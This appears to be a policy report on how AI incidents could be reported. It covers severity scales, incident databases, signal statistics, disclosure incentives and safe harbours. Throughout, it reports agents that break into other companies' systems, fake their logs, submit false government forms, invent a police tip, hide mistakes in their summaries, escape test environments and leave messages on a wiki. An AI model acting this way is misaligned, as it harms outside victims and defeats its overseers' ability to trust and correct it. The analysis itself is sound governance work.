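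Developers could also game limits they set themselves. Suppose a company tells its agent to finish a task "using any resources available". If the agent uses an employee's password, the company can say it never forbade this. The federal definition includes implicit limits to close this gap, but the company decides what it implied. This can happen without bad faith, since vague instructions are quicker to write. Companies still have some reason to keep limits strict, because an agent with few limits may delete their files or embarrass them in front of customers.

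A regulator could make gaming harder by requiring developers to file an agent's limits before a test begins. Inspectors could then compare the agent's logs with the dated filing, much as nuclear inspectors compare a reactor's records with its licence. National Law Review notes that one risk assessment can cover several runs under the federal guidance, so companies would not need a new filing for every test.

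The regulator could also require every company to report certain actions, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, falsifying its logs, disabling monitoring or submitting false information to a government. This list would have covered the break-ins and probably the visa applications, however each company had worded its instructions.

OpenAI has suggested something narrower. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. As a reporting trigger, this would cover the Hugging Face breach, and even a failed attempt at one. But any list written after one incident is likely to fit that incident best, and this one would not cover the visa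 applications, because the model used a public form and exposed no confidential information.

### Scoring severity

A severity scale would let companies report the worst events at once and the rest later or not at all. The federal guidance recommends severity scoring, but companies have no shared scale. The nuclear industry's INES scale is a possible model because it covers both the harm done and the safety layers lost. The table applies a similar idea to four cases.

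| Event | Harm | What the agent did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | A company's systems breached | Broke in and faked logs | Hugging Face's own defences |
| Visa applications | Very little | Submitted real forms to a government | The forms were incomplete, and nobody processed them |
| False police tip | Very little | Invented evidence about a murder | The website's spam filter |
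| Mistake hidden in a summary | Depends on how people use the summary | Misreported its own work | Nothing, unless someone checked |

A scale based only on harm would put the visa applications and the police tip at the bottom, and developers might never report them. One reason to take them more seriously is that the developer's own safeguards didn't stop the agent in time in any of the three real cases (last column). The tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person if a spam filter hadn't caught it.

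Anthropic already ranks its incidents partly by how the model behaved. Of its three break-ins, Anthropic was most concerned by the misalignment in the one where the model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

Such judgements are hard to turn into a number. Nuclear analysts can draw on long records of equipment failures, but nobody knows how often an agent that submits a false form goes on to do something worse. Anthropic and the White House had the same basic facts about the visa applications and still disagreed. A scale would not have resolved that without a rule for how much weight to give a harmless intrusion into a government process.

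A company that scores its own incidents also has a reason to choose the lower of two plausible scores, especially near the threshold for reporting. Outside reviewers could discourage this by rescoring a random sample, but they could not rescore events the company never recorded.

### Reporting first and sorting later

By 2022, the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from press reports, had indexed more than 300 incidents, but they also had a backlog of cases that did not meet their definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed adding a looser category, the "issue". An incident would be an event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and an issue would be an alleged harm that had yet to occur or be detected.

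The hardest example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but the editors had not accepted them as incidents because none described a known misidentification. The database could record the system as an issue before anyone showed that it had misidentified a person.

McGregor and colleagues also saw an advantage for future laws. If companies can report an event without admitting that it was an incident, and perhaps have penalties waived, they can disclose it first and settle its classification later. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the wiki episode without first deciding whether it was an incident.

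The drawback is the number of reports. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and hides a mistake in one out of every 10,000. Its developer would have 10,000 events to report each day, more than NASA received from all of US aviation in the whole of February 2026. Finding the serious cases would also take work. If software had screened Anthropic's 141,000 test records and wrongly flagged one in 100, staff would have had to read about 1,400 false alarms to find three break-ins. In English hospitals, a reporting system has already collected reports faster than people could learn from them.

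McGregor and colleagues would reduce the work by grouping repeated events as "variants" of one incident if they share the same system, causes and kind of harm. The 20 visa applications, for example, might become one incident with 19 variants. But someone has to establish that the causes are the same, and a company could hide a new problem by filing it as a variant of an old one.

California will soon have to make some of these choices. One is how to triage information about AI incidents, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

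For very common misbehaviour, a rate may be more useful than individual reports. Unlike NASA, an AI developer can calculate one, because it knows how many conversations its model has had and can check a random sample of them. If hidden mistakes rose from one in 10,000 conversations to one in 1,000 after an update, the developer could report the change as a single event. Reviewers would have to redo some of the model's work to get these figures, since hidden mistakes will not show up in the model's own summary.

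## How can harms be reported when they are spread out or hard to trace?

When a harm is spread over many people or passes through several companies, reports have to come from users, victims and businesses as well as AI developers, because no single group sees enough of the harm. Analysts can then search the reports for patterns, as drug regulators do with side effects. Public databases of AI incidents cannot yet support this kind of analysis because they collect mainly news stories, and a rise in the number of stories does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

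### Who can see the harm?

Investigators of a plane crash usually know within hours where it happened and which airline was flying. Many AI harms are harder to trace because the victim does not know which model was involved, and the company running it does not know that anyone was harmed.

Fraud is the clearest case of a harm that is hard to trace. Scammers reportedly spent 18 months posing as the actor Brad Pitt to a French interior decorator, using AI-made selfies, and took $850,000 from her. She could report the loss and her bank could report the transfers, but neither could tell which software had made the pictures. The software's owner might have seen a request for a picture of a film star, much like thousands of harmless ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 44 scams or attempted scams, including this one, among 962 entries in the AI Incident Database.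 In 9.4% of all entries, nobody had identified the system's developer or whoever was using it. Of those, 80% involved deepfakes (AI-made pictures, video or audio of real people).

Harmful advice leaves better records, but the people who hold them may not see the harm. In another of the database's cases, a helpline chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet. Some users of such a service might believe the advice, and a doctor might see a patient lose weight without knowing about the chatbot. If the helpline rents its model from a developer, the developer may have the conversations without knowing the users are ill. A single conversation may also look harmless, so the damage might show up only if someone compared thousands of users.

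Agents that work through other companies' software divide the evidence further. Suppose a shop buys an ordering agent from a software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The agent misreads a discount and places 300 unwanted orders on a supplier's website. The supplier has the orders, the shop has the bill, the software firm has the agent's settings, and the developer may have a record of the model's output. Any of them could report the event, but explaining it would take information from more than one of them.

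*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detection requires many organisations to monitor for incidents. Automatic monitoring alone is not enough. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A developer that knows about an incident may still not report it. An incident in May 2026 affected RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and came to light only later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says OpenAI did not report it and attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the EU's rules cover.

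### Two databases built from the news

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) as AI's version of aviation's shared accident records. McGregor hoped it would help researchers track incidents across the whole population, which they had no way to do. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news article. Human editors decide whether the article describes an incident and whether that incident is already in the database.

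According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in articles they happened to read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the same task. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated stories. The models also classify each article, and if those labels differ from the event's first label, the majority label is used. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology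 of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event.

AIM's total is hard to interpret. It listed 9,218 incidents when the AIID had 1,460, though Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on much the same news. If a family sues a chatbot company a year after a death, for example, AIM may record the lawsuit as a second incident. It also includes articles about general trends rather than particular events.

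### What gets into the databases

Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach somebody who will report it, the database has to pick up that report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases cleared each hurdle, one in 64 would enter the database.

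Incident databases are most likely to record harm that is sudden and shocking and happens to an English speaker who complains loudly. They may never record a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because no single borrower has the money to pursue the case and no journalist covers it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases also over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

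Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that emotional dependence on chatbots is probably under-counted for a similar reason. All the accounts it collected came from third parties such as journalists and regulators, not from children.

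The totals also depend on where people look. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries between February and April, some because an editor searched Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. A chart of those entries would show a rise in Balkan incidents even if they had not become more common.

### What can people learn from them?

McGregor wanted engineers to use the AIID to avoid one another's mistakes, but news stories seldom contain enough technical detail. Since 2023 its editors have tried to supply that detail by tagging public responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 reports with this tag were not official responses. The few that were promised to improve but did not explain what the company had learned.

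Reports about agents have similar gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Few reports name the model and version, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Its researchers worked around this by recreating reported incidents with current models from four companies. If a current model makes the same mistake, the danger still exists, even if the original model is unknown.

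Reports can also improve safety tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared 336 public records of agent failures with a standard test of how agents respond to attacks. The test left out failures that occurred without an attack. The paper's authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could have influenced which cases they collected. Still, a single well-documented failure without an attack is enough to justify a new test.

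Richards and colleagues find the AIID most valuable for its record of how people react to incidents. For instance, its articles about fake nude images of pupils circulating at a New Jersey high school show what the parents, the school, the police and local politicians each did. The researchers also found tentative signs that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month of harming an organisation, but published a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public.

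### Why a count needs a measure of use

None of this shows whether AI is becoming safer. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If people use chatbots three times as much and each use is half as likely to cause harm, the number of incidents rises by 50%. If journalists also become twice as likely to report each incident, the number of reported incidents triples instead. For much the same reason, NASA's aviation reports cannot be used to calculate how often incidents occur.

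Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in AIM, including duplicates | 8 | 77 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
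| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, a given conversation had become safer, although more people were having harmful ones. Someone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The estimates are rough because they rely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models' replies, which the researchers applied to every other chatbot. Companion apps that many teenagers use may have done worse. The researchers calculated a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% chance that both had risen. The remaining 32% covered changes too small or uncertain to classify.

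They could not do even this much for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because criminals do not publish how often they attempt them. Other substitutes for usage figures can also mislead. The OECD says AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits. Similarly, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the number of accounts a company bans partly reflects how much it spends on catching offenders.

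### What drug regulators do

Drug safety is a closer model for these harms than aviation or nuclear power. Suppose a woman has a heart attack a month after she starts taking a new pill. Her doctor cannot tell from one case whether the pill caused it, but both she and the doctor can report it without proving the cause. Wei and Heim cite MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for drugs and medical devices, as an example of a single system with different forms for different reporters.

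Regulators then look for drugs that attract unusually many reports of one kind. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of reports on this product that mention the harm ÷ share of reports on all other products that mention it

Suppose a regulator used this method for AI. It has 1,000 reports about one model, 40 of which concern emotional dependence, and 10,000 reports about all other models, 100 of which concern emotional dependence. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three such reports about the model and a statistical test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

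The calculation is practical because it does not require the number of people who use each model. Without that number, though, a ratio of 4 shows only that dependence makes up an unusually large share of complaints about the model, not that the model is four times as dangerous.

Publicity could produce the same figure. Suppose the model would normally have attracted 970 reports, ten of them about dependence, which is about 1%, as for other models. Then a newspaper story about people who depend on this model prompts 30 more people to report their own dependence. The regulator now has 1,000 reports, 40 of them about dependence, and the ratio is 4 although the model has not changed.

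Analysts can check for this by recalculating the ratio with only the reports that arrived before the story. But they shouldn't discard the later reports, because a story may help people recognise a real harm. The next step is to study the model directly, for example by comparing a random sample of its conversations with a random sample of another model's.

The ratio also cannot detect a harm that all models cause equally. If every chatbot encouraged dependence to the same degree, every ratio would be about 1. To detect that harm, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

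Patients can usually read a drug's name on the box, but someone who complains about a shop's chatbot rarely knows whose model it uses, and the shop may change models overnight. Without the name and version, analysts cannot calculate a ratio for any model. Drug and device regulators also do not rely only on volunteers. Wei and Heim cite an analysis estimating that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers, which must report by law.

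### Models that run out of sight

When a company offers a model through its own website, it can at least keep records of what people do with it. When it releases an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run, it may learn how many people download the model but not what they ask it or what it does.

In an October 2026 memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, because the original developer cannot observe incidents involving open models. Reports could come from the cloud company that hosts a model, the firm that builds an app on it and the business that uses the app.

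They also object to New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers based on how much money and computing power they use for training. They would rather judge risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and what tools it has. A small open model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that can only chat.

This would bring in many small businesses that have never filed a safety report. Matias and Zhang want public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who investigate them, so a business should not rely on its agent's account of what went wrong.

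A fraudster who runs a model on his own computer will not report himself, so reports can only come from his victims, their banks and the platforms he uses. If those reports identify the model, its developer can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Tracing agents and asking victims

Incidents would be easier to trace if each agent had an identifier, a code it sends with every request to a website. The supplier with 300 unwanted orders could then look up which company was running the agent and ask it to stop. If the lookup also gave the model's name and version, the supplier could include them in a report.

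Identifiers would work best for businesses that have no reason to conceal their agents. A criminal could remove or forge an identifier, and an agent that had escaped from a test might not carry one. Websites could refuse to serve unidentified agents, but they would first have to tell those agents apart from people. Identifiers would also do little for a scam victim, who sees a picture or hears a voice but never receives the agent's request.

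For many harms, reports have to start with the people affected. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, most consumers with a faulty product complained to the retailer or service provider, and only 26% told the manufacturer. If AI users behave the same way, they will complain to the app maker, and the model's developer will hear about it only if the app maker passes the complaint on. Some developers have no form for reporting harm, and existing forms do not always ask what harm occurred. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems.

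A useful form would ask only for what victims know, such as what happened, when, and in which app. The app maker could add the model and version. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge report harms.

When harms are spread out, reports may need to come from many sources. Pesticides, for example, can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop, many of whom never bought the product. Wei and Heim describe a US system in which poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all collect or share reports. Banks, schools and doctors could do something similar for AI, since they often meet the victims first.

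### One channel or two?

One argument for a single channel is that people often cannot tell which kind of event they have seen. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on an abandoned wiki looked like a nuisance but may have been a precursor of the attack on Hugging Face. Small and large harms may also share a cause. A model's habit of telling people what they want to hear could reinforce a teenager's despair or hide a failed safety test from an engineer. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who favour reporting every incident because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total.

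One reason for separate channels is volume. If thousands of people a day complain about bad advice, staff may take days to reach a report that an agent has disabled its monitoring. The two kinds of report also need different handling. Engineers need to read reports of disabled monitoring closely, quickly and often in secret, because they may reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. Statisticians can take months to analyze complaints about bad advice, and should usually publish what they find.

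The best arrangement is probably a single place to send reports, with separate teams to handle different kinds. The US Coast Guard's reporting centre already sorts very different emergencies this way. Some reports will reach the wrong team, so the team that handles complaints from the public would need a quick way to pass on anything that looks like a precursor.

Neither channel will be enough for the most common and most private harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the platforms instead. A survey that asked 10,000 teenagers whether anyone had made a fake nude image of them would better show how common this is than newspaper stories about individual schools.

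## Will a few rival companies report honestly?

Frontier developers will probably report events that outsiders would discover anyway and stay quiet about many others, unless governments make reporting less damaging or concealment riskier. Only about half a dozen companies train the most capable models, so removing a company's name from a report does little to hide which company wrote it. These companies also compete for the same customers, whereas US nuclear operators hardly competed when they began sharing their mistakes. But a government can monitor so few companies far more closely than it can hundreds of thousands of pilots.

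### Hiding one company among six

NASA can publish a pilot's story without her name because thousands of other pilots could have told it. Suppose an AI version of ASRS published this account: "During a test of hacking skills, a developer's agents reached the internet through a service for fetching software and broke into another company." Anyone who followed the news in July 2026 would know the developer was OpenAI. An event that never made the news could be almost as easy to trace. If only three of the six developers run that kind of test, and only one of the three had an unreleased model at the time, a report that mentions both the test and the unreleased model identifies the company.

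Analysts could remove more of the detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. "An agent exceeded its permissions during a test" could describe an incident at any developer, but an engineer at another company could not tell from it what to fix. Broad categories work worst for new problems. If analysts waited until four of the six companies had reported a failure before describing it, most of the industry would have experienced it before anyone received a warning.

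Confidentiality is more realistic than anonymity, provided the law also stops the recipient from using the report to punish the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that the law can require reports and still protect whoever makes them. It also suggests giving more detail to a court, or to researchers who need to reproduce an event, than to the public. However, an AI company would depend almost entirely on the recipient's discretion, because there are so few companies that even a partial leak could reveal which one filed the report.

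### What a company stands to lose

A pilot who reports to NASA mainly wants to keep her certificate, and a single agency decides whether she does. An AI company faces more risks from reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. A regulator could then fine the company, a rival could use its technical details, and a campaign group could publicise its failures. Victims could also sue, and no regulator alone can guarantee that they won't.

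Investors can also give companies a reason to report honestly. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa applications, according to Hoefer. A publicly traded company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about important risks. This makes a major incident harder to hide, but a near miss that nobody outside noticed might still seem too small to mention.

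Fear of lawsuits can affect what a company learns as well as what it tells others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. They may then hide the findings of an investigation so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. The paper says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to think AI will be different.

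The US government has so far done little to reduce these fears. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said the group would work closely with the Justice Department and planned to involve the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. All three agencies enforce the law against companies, whereas NASA cannot punish pilots.

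### A simple model of the choice

A simple model can show how these fears affect a company's decision. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it uses four quantities:

- **D** is the cost to the company if the event becomes known.
- **p** is the chance that the event comes out even if the company says nothing.
- **F** is the extra penalty if the event comes out and the company has concealed it.
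- **B** is the relief the company receives for reporting.

A company that reports pays D − B. A company that stays silent pays D + F if the event comes out and nothing if it does not, so its expected cost is p(D + F). It saves money by reporting if:

D − B < p(D + F)

This rearranges to:

D(1 − p) < B + pF

The left side is the expected cost a company avoids by staying silent, and the right side is the relief it gets for reporting plus the expected penalty for concealment.

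Suppose D = 100, p = 0.3, F = 50 and B = 0. The left side is 100 × 0.7 = 70, and the right side is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the company stays silent. It would lose 100 by reporting and an expected 45 by staying silent.

The table shows how much each of the other quantities would have to change on its own to alter the decision, and which policies could affect that quantity.

| Lever | Level needed if nothing else changes | Policies that could help | Position in late 2026 |
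|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for reporting (B) | More than 55 | Safe harbours, credit for good faith, reliable secrecy | Mostly proposals |
| Penalty for concealment (F) | More than about 233 | Larger fines, a legal duty to report near misses | State and EU fines, mainly for failing to report harmful events |
| Chance of discovery (p) | More than about 67% | Audits, inspectors, preserved logs, protection for whistleblowers | Voluntary promises and a few state rules |

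Smaller changes can work in combination. If p rises to 0.5, F to 70 and B to 20, the company avoids an expected cost of 50 by staying silent but gains 20 + 35 = 55 by reporting, so it now reports.

Secrecy can count as relief, but it may not be enough. Suppose 60 of the 100 comes from bad publicity, which a confidential report would avoid. The event still has a 30% chance of coming out another way, so secrecy is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42. That is less than the 55 the company needs, and secrecy is worth even less if readers can guess which company sent the report.

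The chance of discovery matters most for near misses inside a company. If that chance is close to zero, even a very large fine has little effect, because the company does not expect to pay it. An attack on another business is easier to discover because the victim may find the evidence. A system that relies on penalties will therefore collect more reports of events with outside victims than of internal near misses, even if near misses are more common.

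Real companies do not know D or p precisely, and their staff may report an event because they think that reporting it is right. A manager may also conceal a failure because she wants to keep her job, even when reporting it would be better for the company.

### Safe harbours for companies

A safe harbour raises B. GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Near misses are a sensible place to start because they leave no victims who would lose their right to compensation. SAFE, the exchange that Nvidia and others proposed, has no safe harbour, and TinyFish questions whether companies would have any reason to use it without protection from enforcement or real anonymity.

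The FAA's conditions for waiving pilots' penalties would need changes to suit AI companies. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, but developers hardly ever intend their agents to break into someone else's system, so almost every incident would meet this condition. A stricter condition would be that the developer had taken the precautions it promised in its published safety framework. The FAA also denies the waiver to pilots it has found in violation within the previous five years. A developer that runs millions of agent sessions might have its first violation within days and then have no protection for five years.

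A safe harbour that forgave every reported failure would also give companies less reason to prevent failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety rules. That would still allow narrower protection. For example, a law could waive the fine for a promptly reported near miss and keep the engineers' analysis out of court, while leaving anyone the company had harmed free to sue using other evidence.

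### Fines and the chance of getting caught

California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected fine is at most $300,000. A company would then save money by reporting only if the publicity, lawsuits and other consequences of the event becoming known would cost it less than about $430,000. A lost contract or one serious lawsuit could cost far more.

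The EU's fines are much larger. A company facing the €600 million maximum from the earlier example would have an expected fine of up to €180 million. By the same calculation, reporting would be worthwhile for events that would cost up to about €257 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a court might reduce the fine.

These fines also apply only when the law requires a report, and the EU and California rarely require one before harm has occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes escalating some cases sooner. For example, a developer might discover that a model has helped a user with a biological weapon, but not learn what the user did next. The paper proposes escalating such a case if severe and irreversible harm is likely, time is short, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

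Federal penalties are even less certain because the Super Intelligence Force named none when it told companies to report incidents. According to Tam's *United States*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reporting and independent audits, but none had become law by late November.

Audits can make concealment riskier without larger fines. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam. Kupor told CNBC that the federal government would not just "sit around and wait for the companies" to vouch for their own work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If that access included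 the relevant logs, evaluators could discover an incident before the company decided whether to announce it, but they would also need to be free to speak about what they found.

Employees who blow the whistle and victims who keep good records can also raise the chance of discovery. But companies typically keep their security logs for only 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar. If a developer waits longer than that to tell a victim, the victim may no longer be able to check what the agent did.

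### What companies did in 2026

The best-known delays of 2026 had different causes. TechRadar counts 72 days before Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, 84 days between the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's notice to the government, and about four months before Google confirmed that Gemini had breached three companies. Fischer and Presta give shorter figures for OpenAI and Google, about one month and nearly two months. If those count from when each company learned of the event, the delays break down roughly like this:

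| Event | Before the company knew | After the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 days | Less than two weeks |
| Breach of the Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About eight weeks | About a month |
| Breach of three companies (Google) | About two months | Nearly two months |

The model concerns only the last column, because a company cannot decide whether to report something it has not noticed. Anthropic did not notice the false tip for 72 days, so its silence during that time was not a choice. Better monitoring would have helped then, but a safe harbour would not have. Hoefer reports that the police, who had to deal with the tip, criticised the whole delay.

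Google's conduct fits the model best. It confirmed the breaches only after a newspaper asked about them, when staying silent would have done little to protect it. It may also have had legitimate reasons to wait, since an outside laboratory had run the test and someone had to establish what had happened. OpenAI's delay in Australia is harder to explain as a calculated choice. It eventually sent the notice to a general public inbox, which suggests poor preparation at least as much as an attempt to hide the breach.

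In a contrary case from the same period, Anthropic itself told the government about the 20 visa applications, even though the State Department had not processed any of them. Officials might have found the forms on their own, but they might also have discarded them as incomplete. The Force responded by publicly demanding full transparency and redress for those affected, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Jay Clayton, the Force's leader, later said of companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

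Holding Anthropic responsible for what its model did is reasonable, but other developers saw the company come forward and receive a public rebuke with no visible relief. How the government treats the first companies to report will affect how much relief the next ones expect.

### OpenAI starts publishing reports

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but the plans did not commit it to telling the public.

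OpenAI changed its position on disclosure after outsiders exposed one of its incidents. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki, which the agents used as a message board. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

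OpenAI published the framework later that month. Any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams. The teams work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then consider whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, which may require a broader safety review or notifying someone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

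The first six reports covered the previous six months. In some incidents, models concealed mistakes or wrote instructions for themselves into summaries of their work. In others, models uploaded files to the internet to create citations, or agents shared files with one another without permission.

These reports are evidence against the simplest version of the model. Without them, outsiders would probably never have learned that an AI model had hidden a mistake from OpenAI's staff, and no law clearly required OpenAI to tell them. OpenAI may value a reputation for candour, or its staff may want other researchers to study the problem. The framework also makes concealment a little harder, because an employee who flags an incident creates a record and can later ask why the company never published it.

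However, the model would predict more candour about minor incidents than about serious ones, and the framework gives OpenAI the most freedom over the cases most likely to damage the company. OpenAI could investigate a complex case for months without missing a deadline. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI could also change it after an embarrassing event. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune in September 2026 that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like these and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

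Published cases cannot show how much a company leaves out. OpenAI warned that its six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Some incidents may also be missing because nobody at the company has noticed them. In July Zvi Mowshowitz described on his blog, thezvi, how OpenAI's models had escaped from closed test environments to announce publicly that they had finished their work. He noted that the models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out.

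Auditors could estimate the share of incidents that go unreported by reviewing a random sample of agent sessions, as US health inspectors did with hospital medical records. If they found 40 reportable incidents and the company had reported ten of them, the company would be missing or withholding about three-quarters. The audit would still miss incidents that left no trace in the logs.

### Do AI developers share a fate?

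After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant. Simpson, Ortega and Trager argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power and could play an important role in AI. Whether such groups can get AI companies to admit mistakes depends partly on whether the companies also believe that an accident at one of them could threaten them all.

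A report may also help other companies avoid an accident that would hurt the company that sent it. This adds a further benefit, S, to the right side of the model. In the original example, the company reports only if S exceeds 55. If an accident would close the industry and each company would lose 1,000, a report that makes the accident 6 percentage points less likely gives an S of 60, and the company reports. If the accident would only pause the industry temporarily and each company would lose 200, the same reduction in risk gives an S of 12, and the company stays silent.

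AI developers have some reason to fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on all of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers called for rules on the whole industry. A deadly accident could lead to much tighter limits. But no accident has yet closed an AI company, let alone the whole industry.

Competition also reduces the benefit of sharing. Nuclear utilities were mostly regional monopolies, while a business can often switch from one AI developer's model to another's by changing some software. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A developer might therefore worry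 that describing a failure in detail, including how the model was trained, would help a competitor catch up.

Companies may also disagree about whether tighter rules would hurt them. Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic call for regulation partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals, according to Mills (2026), *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. If new rules cost a small competitor more than they cost OpenAI, an accident that led to those rules would hurt the competitor more.

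Governments could create some shared interest. If developers had to share the cost of a major accident, as US nuclear operators do, each would have a financial reason to warn the others. But careful companies might object to paying for careless ones, and governments would have to decide which developers must join.

### Sharing between rivals

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a channel for warning one another under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which they signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously.

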